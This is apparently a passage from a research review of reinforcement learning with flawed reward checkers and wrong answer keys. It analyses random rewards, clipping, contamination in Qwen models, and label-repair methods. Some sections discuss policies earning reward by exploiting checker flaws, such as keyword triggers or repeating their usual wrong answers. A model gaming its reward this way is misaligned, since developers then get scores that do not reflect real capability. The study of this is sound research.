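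Occasional correct verdicts may help less with a faulty key than in the arithmetic task. There, one response could satisfy both checkers by containing both the trigger and the right answer. On a discriminating invoice, the correct key and the rule's key contain different answers, so no single answer can match both. If the developer uses the correct key on one update in ten, the other nine will still reward following the rule.

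A wrong entry in the key rewards only one answer to one question, whereas a keyword earns reward on every question. The wrong entry affects the policy's answers to other questions only if the policy generalises from it.

Lv and colleagues' flipped questions resemble wrong keys more closely because the error affects every rollout on a question. But flipping a question rewards all wrong answers equally, whereas a wrong key rewards only one. The flips also followed no rule that the policy could learn from the questions. The published results cover at most a third of the training questions, so the policy had little chance to memorise anything. Training that tolerates 40% flips therefore may not tolerate a key in which a rule got 40% of the answers wrong.

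Gupta and Joshi's survey describes no RLVR experiment in which researchers planted a rule in the answer key itself. In the closest experiments, researchers used wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes or reversed the criteria in a grading rubric. The reversal cut one policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9. The arithmetic task would suit an experiment with a planted rule. A program could write a key that is correct except on six-term sums, where it leaves out the last number. Testing the policy on new six-term sums, graded against the true totals, would then show whether it had learned to add all the numbers or to drop the last one.

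## Random rewards and wrong answer keys for Qwen2.5-Math

If a coin flip decides every reward, both error rates are 0.5 and J is zero, so Rad and colleagues' equation predicts that the policy will drift without improving. If every entry in the answer key is wrong, right answers never earn a reward and J is negative, so the policy should get worse. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many RLVR researchers use. Its MATH-500 score rose by more than 20 points in both cases.

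Other researchers have since disputed why random rewards helped, and whether the wrong answers were really wrong.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. To make the wrong key, they had the model answer each problem 64 times before training and stored its most common answer. They then kept only the problems on which that answer disagreed with the true key. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 training steps the results were:

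| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True key | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong key | The same, but only on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the prompt asks for | 13.8 |

These figures vary between rounds of experiments. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's post in the newsletter Interconnects, reports earlier gains of 24.6 points for the true key, 21.2 for the wrong key, 19.8 for format and 15.8 for random rewards. Format and random rewards switched order between the two sets of results, so small differences between the flawed rewards mean little.

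Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly gained little from random rewards or the wrong key, or got worse. Qwen models gained less on newer questions. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards and the wrong key each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, while the true key added 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the model's release, the flawed rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions.

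### Solutions written as Python programs

Shao and colleagues looked at how the model wrote its solutions to find out what random rewards had changed. Before training, 65% of its responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, usually followed by output the model made up, since it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

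In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, most responses containing "python" were wrong, and training with a checker that accepted all of them led to collapse. Shao and colleagues ran almost the same experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, giving a reward of 1 to responses that contained "python" and 0 to all others. More than 99% of the model's responses contained code after 20 steps, but accuracy went up. The word had a positive conditional advantage for this model on these problems.

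A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. When the researchers made each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Any training that amplifies existing habits would therefore help one model and could hurt another.

The switch to code doesn't explain the whole gain. If responses with and without code had kept their original accuracies, raising the share with code to 95.6% would have brought the score to about 59%. With random rewards the score reached about 71%, so at least one of the two kinds of response must also have become more accurate.

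Shao and colleagues also required responses to avoid the word "python" to earn a reward. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong answer key raised its MATH-500 score as much as before. They suggest that training can also bring out other useful habits, such as avoiding repetition. A reward for avoiding repetition alone also raised the model's score.

### How clipping could favour existing habits

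Random rewards are as likely to lower a response's probability as to raise it, whatever the response contains. The response's average advantage is zero, and without clipping the average update is zero too. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping makes the average update nonzero.

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. During these updates, it compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model produced the rollout. The ratio of the two, R, starts at 1. With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once R passes 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops lowering it once R falls below 0.8. Averaged over random rewards, this gives:

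| Ratio R | Positive advantage | Negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | No effect | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | No effect | Lowers the probability | Down |

Clipping therefore tends to return a token's probability to the range around its old value. This range is wider for likely tokens. If a token starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can push the token up but never down. If a token starts at 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, so a rise of more than 0.004 triggers the downward push. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, probability moves towards whatever the model already tended to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes Python code.

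They tested this by removing clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps R at 1. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose during training, along with the share of code and the accuracy. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly flat and accuracy did not reliably improve, although some runs with clipping switched off reached high accuracy, apparently by chance.

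### Questions the model had already seen

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included MATH-500. To check, they gave models only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. For example, given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word ("2²⁴ a perfect nth power?") and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

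These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

| Test | Model | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's input didn't contain enough information to do the task, as with the natural language inference classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, so the model must have seen many of these problems in training. It didn't have this advantage on LiveMathBench, which is newer.

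Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions at a time and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers were often long decimals, the reward gave partial credit for coming close. With correct answers, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards or the model's own most common wrong answers, training was unstable, and any gains were small on five-step expressions and faded on ten-step ones. Reversing the correct reward made the model quickly get worse.

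They conclude that random rewards helped the model recall memorised answers. Their explanation still relies on clipping. The tokens of a memorised answer have a high probability, like the 0.85 token in the example, so clipping can only raise it. In ten-step expressions, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so clipping could raise or lower it.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this with an analysis of models' internal activations, and finds the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. Random, wrong and correct rewards also improved performance on the same subset of LiveMathBench questions, which suggests the small gains there didn't depend on whether the rewards tracked correctness.

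Memorised answers can't be the full explanation, though. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in well-known problems, where a recalled answer would be wrong. When they rewrote the same problem with a different story, the model stopped writing code. Interconnects suggests that Qwen's developers had trained it on many near-copies of test problems with different numbers. Random arithmetic removes both the memorised answers and the familiar methods, so Wu and colleagues' experiment can't separate their effects.

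### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from an unusually low starting point. The model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, which Shao and colleagues used, and 63.2% with a prompt from another project. The best of the five prompts they tried was a passage of meaningless Latin text, which gave 68.8%. That 19.4-point improvement over the default is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. The share of responses with a readable final answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so better formatting can't explain most of the improvement.

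Wu and colleagues traced a similar effect to the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained on conversations, and it did much better without the template. They found that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also measured how far the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, differed from official or standardised results.

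### Is the clipping effect large enough?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. They repeated the random-reward experiment with the same main settings and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues reported.

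They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this ratio alone doesn't rule out the correction as an explanation. With random rewards, the larger part points in a random direction at each update and mostly cancels out, while a small push in a constant direction adds up. After n updates, the random pushes add up to about √n times the size of one push, and the constant pushes to n times. A constant push 17 times smaller would catch up after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, which is within the length of these runs. The correction may be too small or too variable in direction for this to happen.

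Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the policy more predictable. The policy's entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many responses and low when it favours a few, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve either way. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes clipping as an overlooked confounding factor in RLVR experiments. Two studies with different clipping settings may therefore get different results from the same reward.

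Chen and colleagues propose that strong models are more likely to benefit from random rewards, and they offer this explanation in place of clipping and contamination. Without clipping, a Llama model previously trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its training became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is weaker but may also have seen the test, did not make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuated without improving when it was trained on a harder dataset.

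Their theory explains why strong models stay stable better than it explains why they improve. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are right. With a perfect checker, and before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the right rollouts have a total advantage of 8 × 0.5 = 4. If 14 are right, their total is 14 × 0.125 = 1.75. Random rewards reduce both totals to zero on average. A stronger model loses less because it had less to gain from correct rewards, but this doesn't explain why it would improve. The Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, since Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the teacher model showed signs of exposure to MATH-500.

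Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that random rewards amplified habits that happened to suit an old test. Shao and colleagues, the original researchers, now write similarly in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a random or otherwise meaningless reward as a control. If a new method does no better than the control, the model may have learned nothing from the method's reward.

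### Checking the wrong answers

Unlike a random reward, the wrong answer key rewards the same answer to a problem every time. Training on it added 24.1 points, only 5.0 fewer than training on the true key, and some researchers took this as evidence that RLVR can tolerate very bad data. Zhu and Kang checked 20 random entries in the wrong key and found that eight were right.

Some problems have several valid answers, but the original key held only one, so other valid answers were marked wrong. In other cases, the software that compared answers marked a correct answer wrong because its format differed from the key's.

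Zhu and Kang then checked the whole key in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original answer and listed every correct answer.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong entry with each answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 judged the entries that still appeared to be wrong, looking for equivalent answers that the program had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of its judgements by hand, added the mistakes they found to its instructions, and repeated the process with a new sample.

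The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. GPT-5 Pro could also have listed a wrong answer as correct, but then the procedure would only have removed a truly wrong answer from the key, making the dataset smaller without adding right answers.

The procedure removed 16.4% of the entries, much less than the 40% found to be right in the first sample, and left 12,769. If only 16.4% of the entries were right, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. The first sample may have been unusual, or the cleaned key may still contain some right answers. If it does, the experiments that follow would understate the harm of a completely wrong key.

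### What the truly wrong key cost

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned wrong key and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. The model trained on the wrong key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). Some of the AIME and AMC questions were published after Qwen2.5-Math-7B was released, so it couldn't have memorised those.

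The wrong key also did no better than a format reward, which gave the model credit for putting any answer in a box. Shao and colleagues had suggested that a wrong key might work partly as a format reward, since the model has to finish a solution and present an answer to match the key. They had also suggested that many wrong answers are close to the truth, so matching them mostly rewards sound reasoning. If rewarding sound reasoning in this way had helped much, the wrong key should have done better than the format reward.

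An answer key filled with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 was far worse, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. Such a key differs from the random reward, which gives every response the same chance of being rewarded.

Zhu and Kang argue that the earlier claims about training on wrong answers are invalid because the old key contained some right ones. Their own results suggest that those right answers explain only part of the difference between the two experiments. When they varied the share of wrong entries, the loss in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. If the growth is roughly even, correcting 16.4% of a wrong key would recover one or two points. But the gap between the true and wrong keys on MATH-500 was 4.0 points smaller in the original experiment than in theirs (5.0 versus 9.0).

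Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high as in the original experiment and made only one update per batch. With a single update, clipping should have had almost no effect, so if it helped Qwen2.5-Math in the original experiment, it couldn't do so here. These differences don't affect the comparison between Zhu and Kang's own runs, which all used the same settings.

### More reward but fewer solvable problems

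The model trained on the wrong answer key earned 149% more reward during training than the one trained on correct answers. Part of this advantage was there from the start, because each answer in the wrong key had been the model's most common answer to that question and was therefore easier to match than the right one.

Zhu and Kang call the result a confirmation bias loop. The model gives its usual wrong answer, earns a reward, and becomes more likely to give that answer again. Its entropy was 9% lower on average than with correct answers, and its responses were shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME instead of 1,343.

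The loop also affected pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. The model trained on the wrong key did slightly better than the original with a single attempt, but worse with more attempts, by up to 6.1 points. Training on correct answers improved results for every number of attempts.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. With eight attempts, it has an 83% chance of getting the question right at least once. If training raises the wrong answer to 90% and cuts the right one to 4%, that chance falls to 28%. A test that scores only the model's most likely answer would detect no change, because that answer is wrong both before and after training.

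The timing suggests that memorising may also have contributed. Accuracy with the wrong key peaked after about 200 steps and then fell, while with correct answers it kept rising until about step 600. At 64 questions per step, one pass through the 12,769 questions takes 200 steps, so the decline began around when the model started seeing the same wrong answers again.

### Half the key wrong

Most real answer keys are only partly wrong, so Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO on a key with half its entries wrong. These included Cai and colleagues' forward correction, for which Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates, and changes to clipping. None of the five improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the tests, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained with correct answers.

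Two of these methods try to remove unhelpful data by discarding questions on which every rollout earns the same reward. This filter works poorly when the answer key contains a mistake that the model also makes. If the model gives the stored wrong answer in about half of its attempts, the rewards are mixed, so the filter keeps the question and it looks especially informative.

Even 10% wrong entries in the answer key lowered accuracy a little, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Others, including Rahman and colleagues, have reported much higher tolerance for wrong entries.

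### Human mistakes in database queries

People and models make different mistakes, so Zhu and Kang ran another experiment on answers written by human annotators. They used BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model earns the reward if its query returns the same result as the annotator's.

Zhu and Kang selected 600 training items at random. One researcher proposed any necessary corrections to each item, another checked them, and a third settled disagreements. They corrected 372 items (62%), then trained five models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, once on the original answers and once on the corrected ones.

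The test set was 498 other questions, 161 of which another team had already corrected. All five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original answers. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either.

This is better evidence about ordinary labelling errors than the mathematics experiment, because nobody chose these mistakes to match what a model already tended to say. It also covers several model families, and the test questions had correct answers. But it doesn't show what the models learned instead of the task. They may have learned the annotators' habits, such as a typical way of misreading a vague question, or the contradictory rewards may only have slowed them down. Scoring both versions of each model against the uncorrected test answers as well would help distinguish these possibilities. A model that learned the annotators' habits should match their mistakes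 on new questions more often than the version trained on corrected answers.

### Can a policy exploit its own mistakes?

Gupta and Joshi classify wrong entries like those in the mathematics answer key as systematic errors that a policy cannot exploit. This is true if exploiting an error means finding a trick that works on every question, such as adding the word "Certainly".

But with the completely wrong key, a policy could still earn far more by repeating its usual mistakes than by solving every problem correctly, which would earn nothing. By this measure, the error was exploitable. Gupta and Joshi say that a policy's existing tendencies decide whether it finds an exploitable error. Here the researchers had built the key from those tendencies, so the policy didn't have to search for a way to exploit it.

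In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. If we treat giving the usual answer as the trigger here, it was also very common, and its conditional advantage was negative because it was always wrong on the questions in this key. Yet Zhu and Kang's model declined much less, probably because the key rewarded a different answer to each question, so the policy had no single phrase or format that could replace the mathematics. Its usual answer might also be right on a new question.

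The category "not exploitable" therefore combines two properties that don't always occur together: whether a wrong answer earns more reward, and whether the behaviour that earns it carries over to new questions. Zhu and Kang's results establish the first. The fall in pass@k is consistent with the second, but a general loss of variety in the model's responses could also explain it.

A more direct test would use new questions on which the original model's most common answer is wrong. Researchers could measure how often the model gives that answer after training on the wrong key, and compare that rate with the rate for a copy trained on a format reward. If the rate were higher after training on the wrong key, the policy would have learned to favor its original most common answers even on questions the key didn't cover.

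## Wrong answers that the policy can and cannot produce

Zhu and Kang used a key full of the wrong answers that the model already gave most often. Real keys contain many wrong answers that a model is less likely to give. For example, a typo can put an answer in the key that no model would ever give, and in RLVR that entry never leads to a reward.

### When no rollout matches the key

Take an invoice with 340 due. The policy produces eight rollouts, of which five answer 340 and three answer 310, the subtotal before tax. Their advantages depend on what the key holds:

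| Rollouts | Answer | Key holds 340 (correct) | Key holds 34,000 (a typing slip) | Key holds 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 340 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 310 | −1.29 | 0 | +1.29 |

If the key contains 34,000, all eight rewards are 0, so the policy learns nothing from this invoice. Training pushes the policy away from the right answer if the key contains 310.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, would push the policy hard towards an unlikely label like 34,000. RLVR would do so only if a rollout gave that answer, and it would then make the other seven rollouts less likely, including the correct ones.

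Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*, compared the two methods on the same flawed labels. Their task was to transcribe telephone calls to a bank. The labels came from Whisper, a family of speech recognisers, and the student was a model that had learned from other kinds of recording. For GRPO, they set the reward to 1 minus the word error rate, which counts the wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the label. These are the students' error rates on correctly transcribed test calls:

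| Source of the labels | Errors in the labels | Fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 26.4% | 32.1% | 14.1% | 22.8% |
| Whisper Large-V3 | 14.6% | 17.2% | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Correct transcripts | None | 10.3% | 10.8% | 9.5% |

GRPO did better only when the labels contained mistakes. The reward's partial credit helps explain why. Suppose a ten-word label contains one wrong word that no rollout reproduces, and four rollouts make 0, 1, 1 and 2 mistakes elsewhere. A correct label would give them rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The flawed label lowers each reward by 0.1, which leaves the advantages unchanged. If the reward were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, all four rollouts would get 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the sentence.

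The fine-tuned student copied nearly all the wrong words in its labels. The GRPO student copied 27% of them in labels with 11 or more mistakes, but 68% in labels with a single mistake. Before GRPO, the wrong words appeared in only 10% to 30% of rollouts, so GRPO probably reinforced many of them. Fine-tuning the student first raised that to more than 95%, which explains why GRPO could do little afterwards.

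### Two kinds of wrong entry

Yang and colleagues call a wrong entry inactive if the policy gives it a probability of zero, and active otherwise. By this definition, almost every wrong entry is active, because a language model gives nearly any string some tiny probability. In practice, a wrong entry counts as active if it appears among the rollouts.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions, with eight rollouts per question, and made between 10% and 90% of the key wrong. For inactive entries, they stored strings that the model was unlikely to produce. For active entries, they took wrong answers from the policy's own rollouts during training, because they couldn't reliably choose them in advance. Even if each of 400 wrong answers had a 50% chance of appearing in any one rollout for its question, there would be only a 21% chance that all 400 appeared within their groups of eight.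 Taking answers from the rollouts may be harsher than using an ordinary key, whose entries stay the same when the policy stops giving a particular wrong answer.

Before training, the model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests. When 90% of the entries were wrong but inactive, it reached 36.2%, with only 80 correctly keyed questions to learn from. When 90% were wrong and active, it fell to 21.7%. When 30% to 70% of the entries were wrong, the two kinds of error differed by less than 2 points on mathematics, but on three tests of science and general knowledge, active errors lowered scores by 5 to 8 points more than inactive errors did.

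Inactive entries still waste rollouts, although filters that discard groups with identical rewards can at least keep them out of the update.

### Why accuracy rises before it lags

Accuracy on Yang and colleagues' wrongly keyed questions at first rose with accuracy on the correctly keyed ones, then fell behind. When half the answers in the key were wrong and active, the policy's most common answer still became right on over 60% of each kind of question.

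The early rise is possible because all questions share the same network. If the policy learns to solve equations on correctly keyed questions, it can use that skill on the others too. Yang and colleagues formalise this by following one quantity on each wrongly keyed question:

$$L = \ln\frac{\text{probability of the right answer}}{\text{probability of the stored wrong answer}}$$

If the policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the stored one 10% of the time, L is ln 4, or about 1.4. Let w be the share of the key that is wrong, and let G_c and G_n be the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly keyed questions. The number γ measures how far an update towards the right answer on a correctly keyed question also favours the right answer on a wrongly keyed one. The average change in L is then proportional to

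$$\Delta = \gamma(1-w)\,G_c - w\,G_n$$

The theorem assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the stored wrong one, that γ is positive on average, and that the learning rate is small. If Δ is positive and there are enough rollouts per question, L rises steadily with high probability during early training. If Δ is clearly negative, the wrong answers take over. The two cases meet at a critical share of wrong entries:

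$$w_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

If the advantages are equally large on both kinds of question, the critical share is 50% when γ = 1 and 20% when γ = 0.25.

The theorem assumes these quantities are constant, so it predicts a steady rise or a steady fall and doesn't explain why a rise turns into a lag. One likely reason is that G_c shrinks. Once the policy gets all eight rollouts right on most correctly keyed questions, the rollouts on those questions have zero advantage, while wrongly keyed questions can still produce mixed rewards.

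*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) gives another reason to focus on how training on one question affects the policy's answers to others. At practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that question. Wilson concludes that wrong labels do damage only to the extent that their errors push the policy in a shared direction. However, a small, consistent push towards the same wrong answer could still add up over many passes, especially with only 800 questions.

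A key written by a rule is a bad case on this account because its wrong entries reinforce one another. Every wrong entry in the invoice key pushes the policy towards reporting the largest number. Yang and colleagues' formula includes how correctly keyed questions help with the others, but it has no term for wrong entries reinforcing one another.

### Replacing the key with the policy's own answers

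If right answers emerge even on wrongly keyed questions, a developer could use them to repair the key. Yang and colleagues' method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), does this during training:

1. For about the first five epochs, train on the key as it stands. At each pass, record the most common answer to each question and its share of the eight rollouts.
2. After that, fit a straight line to the recorded shares and check that they are rising by more than 0.05 per epoch.
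3. Check that the current most common answer is also the one that has most often been in the lead.
4. If both checks succeed, reward the most common answer instead of the stored one. Otherwise, keep using the original key.

If the leading answer appears in 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and then 6 of the eight rollouts, its share rises by about 0.08 per epoch, which is enough to meet OLR's slope requirement. An answer that appears in all eight rollouts from the start has a slope of zero, so OLR does not change the answer key's entry. This does little harm if the policy is right and the entry is wrong, because no rollout matches the entry.

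The averages on the six mathematics tests were:

| Share of the key that is wrong | Inactive errors | Inactive errors, with OLR | Active errors | Active errors, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

OLR added an average of 3.6 points with inactive errors and 3.9 with active ones. When half the answer key was wrong, more than 90% of the answers OLR selected were correct. Removing either of its two checks lowered that share by about 20 points.

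The size of the gain is uncertain. When half the answers in the key were active errors, a threshold of 0.05 added 6.4 points, but the five other thresholds Yang and colleagues tried changed the score by −0.1 to +1.9 points. OLR helped larger models less. On the same six tests, it added 1.2 points to Qwen3-8B-Base's score with active errors and 0.3 with inactive ones.

### When the majority is wrong

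OLR checks whether the policy is becoming more consistent, not whether it is right. Yang and colleagues' proof that the replacements are usually correct assumes that the right answer is already the most likely one. More rollouts then make a wrong majority less likely, but they make it more likely if a wrong answer is the most likely one. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The wrong answer wins a vote of nine rollouts about 73% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time.

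On the invoices, a policy that is learning the largest-number rule will answer 2,000 more often at each pass, and both of OLR's checks will succeed. If the developer had corrected that entry to 340 by hand, OLR could replace the correction with 2,000. Yang and colleagues didn't test a key whose errors follow a common rule, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so wrong majorities are most common where a developer most needs help. When majority votes were the whole reward, weaker starting models were also more prone to collapse late in training, according to *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026). OLR was likewise weakest with 90% active errors, where it brought the policy to 25.1%, barely above the 24.8% the policy had scored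 before training.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DE-Venus*, a later software framework, that rollouts from one policy can share a mistake. Their revised version of OLR replaces an answer in the key only if the new answer passes absolute reliability thresholds and beats the old one by a set margin. That should stop a weak majority from changing the key, but a mistake that appears in nearly every rollout could still pass.

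### Tolerance across models and subjects

Rahman and colleagues left the wrong entries in place and asked which models could learn despite them. They selected questions that the model got right in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. To make a wrong entry, they sampled 96 responses and stored the most frequent answer that the checker rejected. The model could therefore produce these wrong answers, at least at the start of training.

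With up to 30% of the key wrong, most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as with a correct key. At higher error rates, Qwen was more tolerant than Llama on mathematics and science. But a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles did worse when 50% or more of the key was wrong, so Qwen models aren't tolerant on every subject. Rahman and colleagues attribute Qwen's tolerance to pretraining on the subject, since graph puzzles are rare in ordinary training text.

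The small number of graph puzzles complicates the comparison with other subjects. Only 882 suitable puzzles were available for the Qwen model, compared with 2,048 questions in the other subjects. A run of 496 updates with 64 questions each goes through the 882 puzzles about 36 times but through 2,048 questions about 15 times, so the policy has more opportunity to memorise the wrong entries for the graph puzzles.

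### Fast rewards and unsupported answers

Rahman and colleagues found that a model's behaviour with correct keys helped to predict its tolerance for wrong ones. They trained each model on just eight questions and recorded when its reward saturated, meaning that it first reached 99% of the highest value in the run:

| Model | Subject | Updates before saturation | With a partly wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
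| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | Kept its gains at 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | Kept its gains at 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | Kept its gains at 70% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | Kept its gains at 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | Worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Science | 61 | Worse from 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | Worse from 50% |

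A model that quickly earns full reward on eight questions may have memorised the answers. Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 before saturating, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7. Llama also matched wrong keys almost as fast as correct ones, which is consistent with memorisation. But the table has only seven cases, and 150 updates is hardly different from 161. Most of the evidence for saturation as a predictor comes from the wide gap between Llama and Qwen.

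Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, although Rahman and colleagues had expected the fast learners to give less varied responses. On mathematics, Llama lacked faithfulness, which they define as reasoning that supports the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A language model judged each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that didn't justify them.

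A policy may learn wrong entries in the key less easily when its answers depend on its working, because it then has to reason wrongly to match them, and the correctly keyed questions discourage that. Lang and colleagues' film-review classifier similarly had difficulty copying mistakes on reviews that resembled correctly labelled ones. If a policy's answers don't depend on its working, it can learn a new answer to one question and change little else.

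Faithfulness is a weaker predictor outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all the models' reasoning supported their answers, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama had similar rates of faithful reasoning. Rahman and colleagues could distinguish the models only by measuring variety among faithful responses. Each measurement used eight questions with 16 responses per question, so the estimates are rough.

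### Training on reasoning first

To test whether better preparation could make Llama more tolerant, Rahman and colleagues took the 3-billion-parameter base model and varied two things. Some copies received the further mathematical pretraining described earlier. Each copy then learned from the same 43,500 problems, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. The traces all ended in correct answers. With 70% of the RLVR key wrong, the results were:

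| Preparation | Final solutions only | Full reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| No further pretraining | No meaningful gain | No meaningful gain |
| Further mathematical pretraining | Modest gain | Largest gain |

Reasoning traces made the models' reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. Rahman and colleagues call them necessary for learning from weak supervision. This is consistent with their experiments that used only eight questions or majority votes, but when the answer keys were wrong, the traces were not enough without further pretraining, which gave some benefit even without the traces.

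Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning before GRPO was harmful when they fine-tuned on the same flawed labels that later supplied the reward. With correct transcripts, fine-tuning first gave their best result. The two studies therefore agree that training on examples first helps if the examples are correct.

### Can a model tolerate 70% wrong entries if none are harmless?

Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong entries grew, with a measurable loss even at 10%. Rahman and colleagues describe Qwen as robust at 70%. The findings conflict partly because the two groups define success differently. A policy can keep most of its improvement over the starting model and still score several points below one trained on a correct key.

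The experiments also differed in ways that could change the size of the loss:

| | Rahman and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics |
| Wrong entry | The most common answer among those the checker rejected | The most common answer overall, if wrong |
| Recheck of wrong entries | None described | Two GPT-5 models, a program and manual samples |
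| Main mathematics tests | MATH-500 and AMC 2023 | MATH-500, AIME 2024–2025 and AMC 2023–2024 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |
| KL penalty | Small | None |

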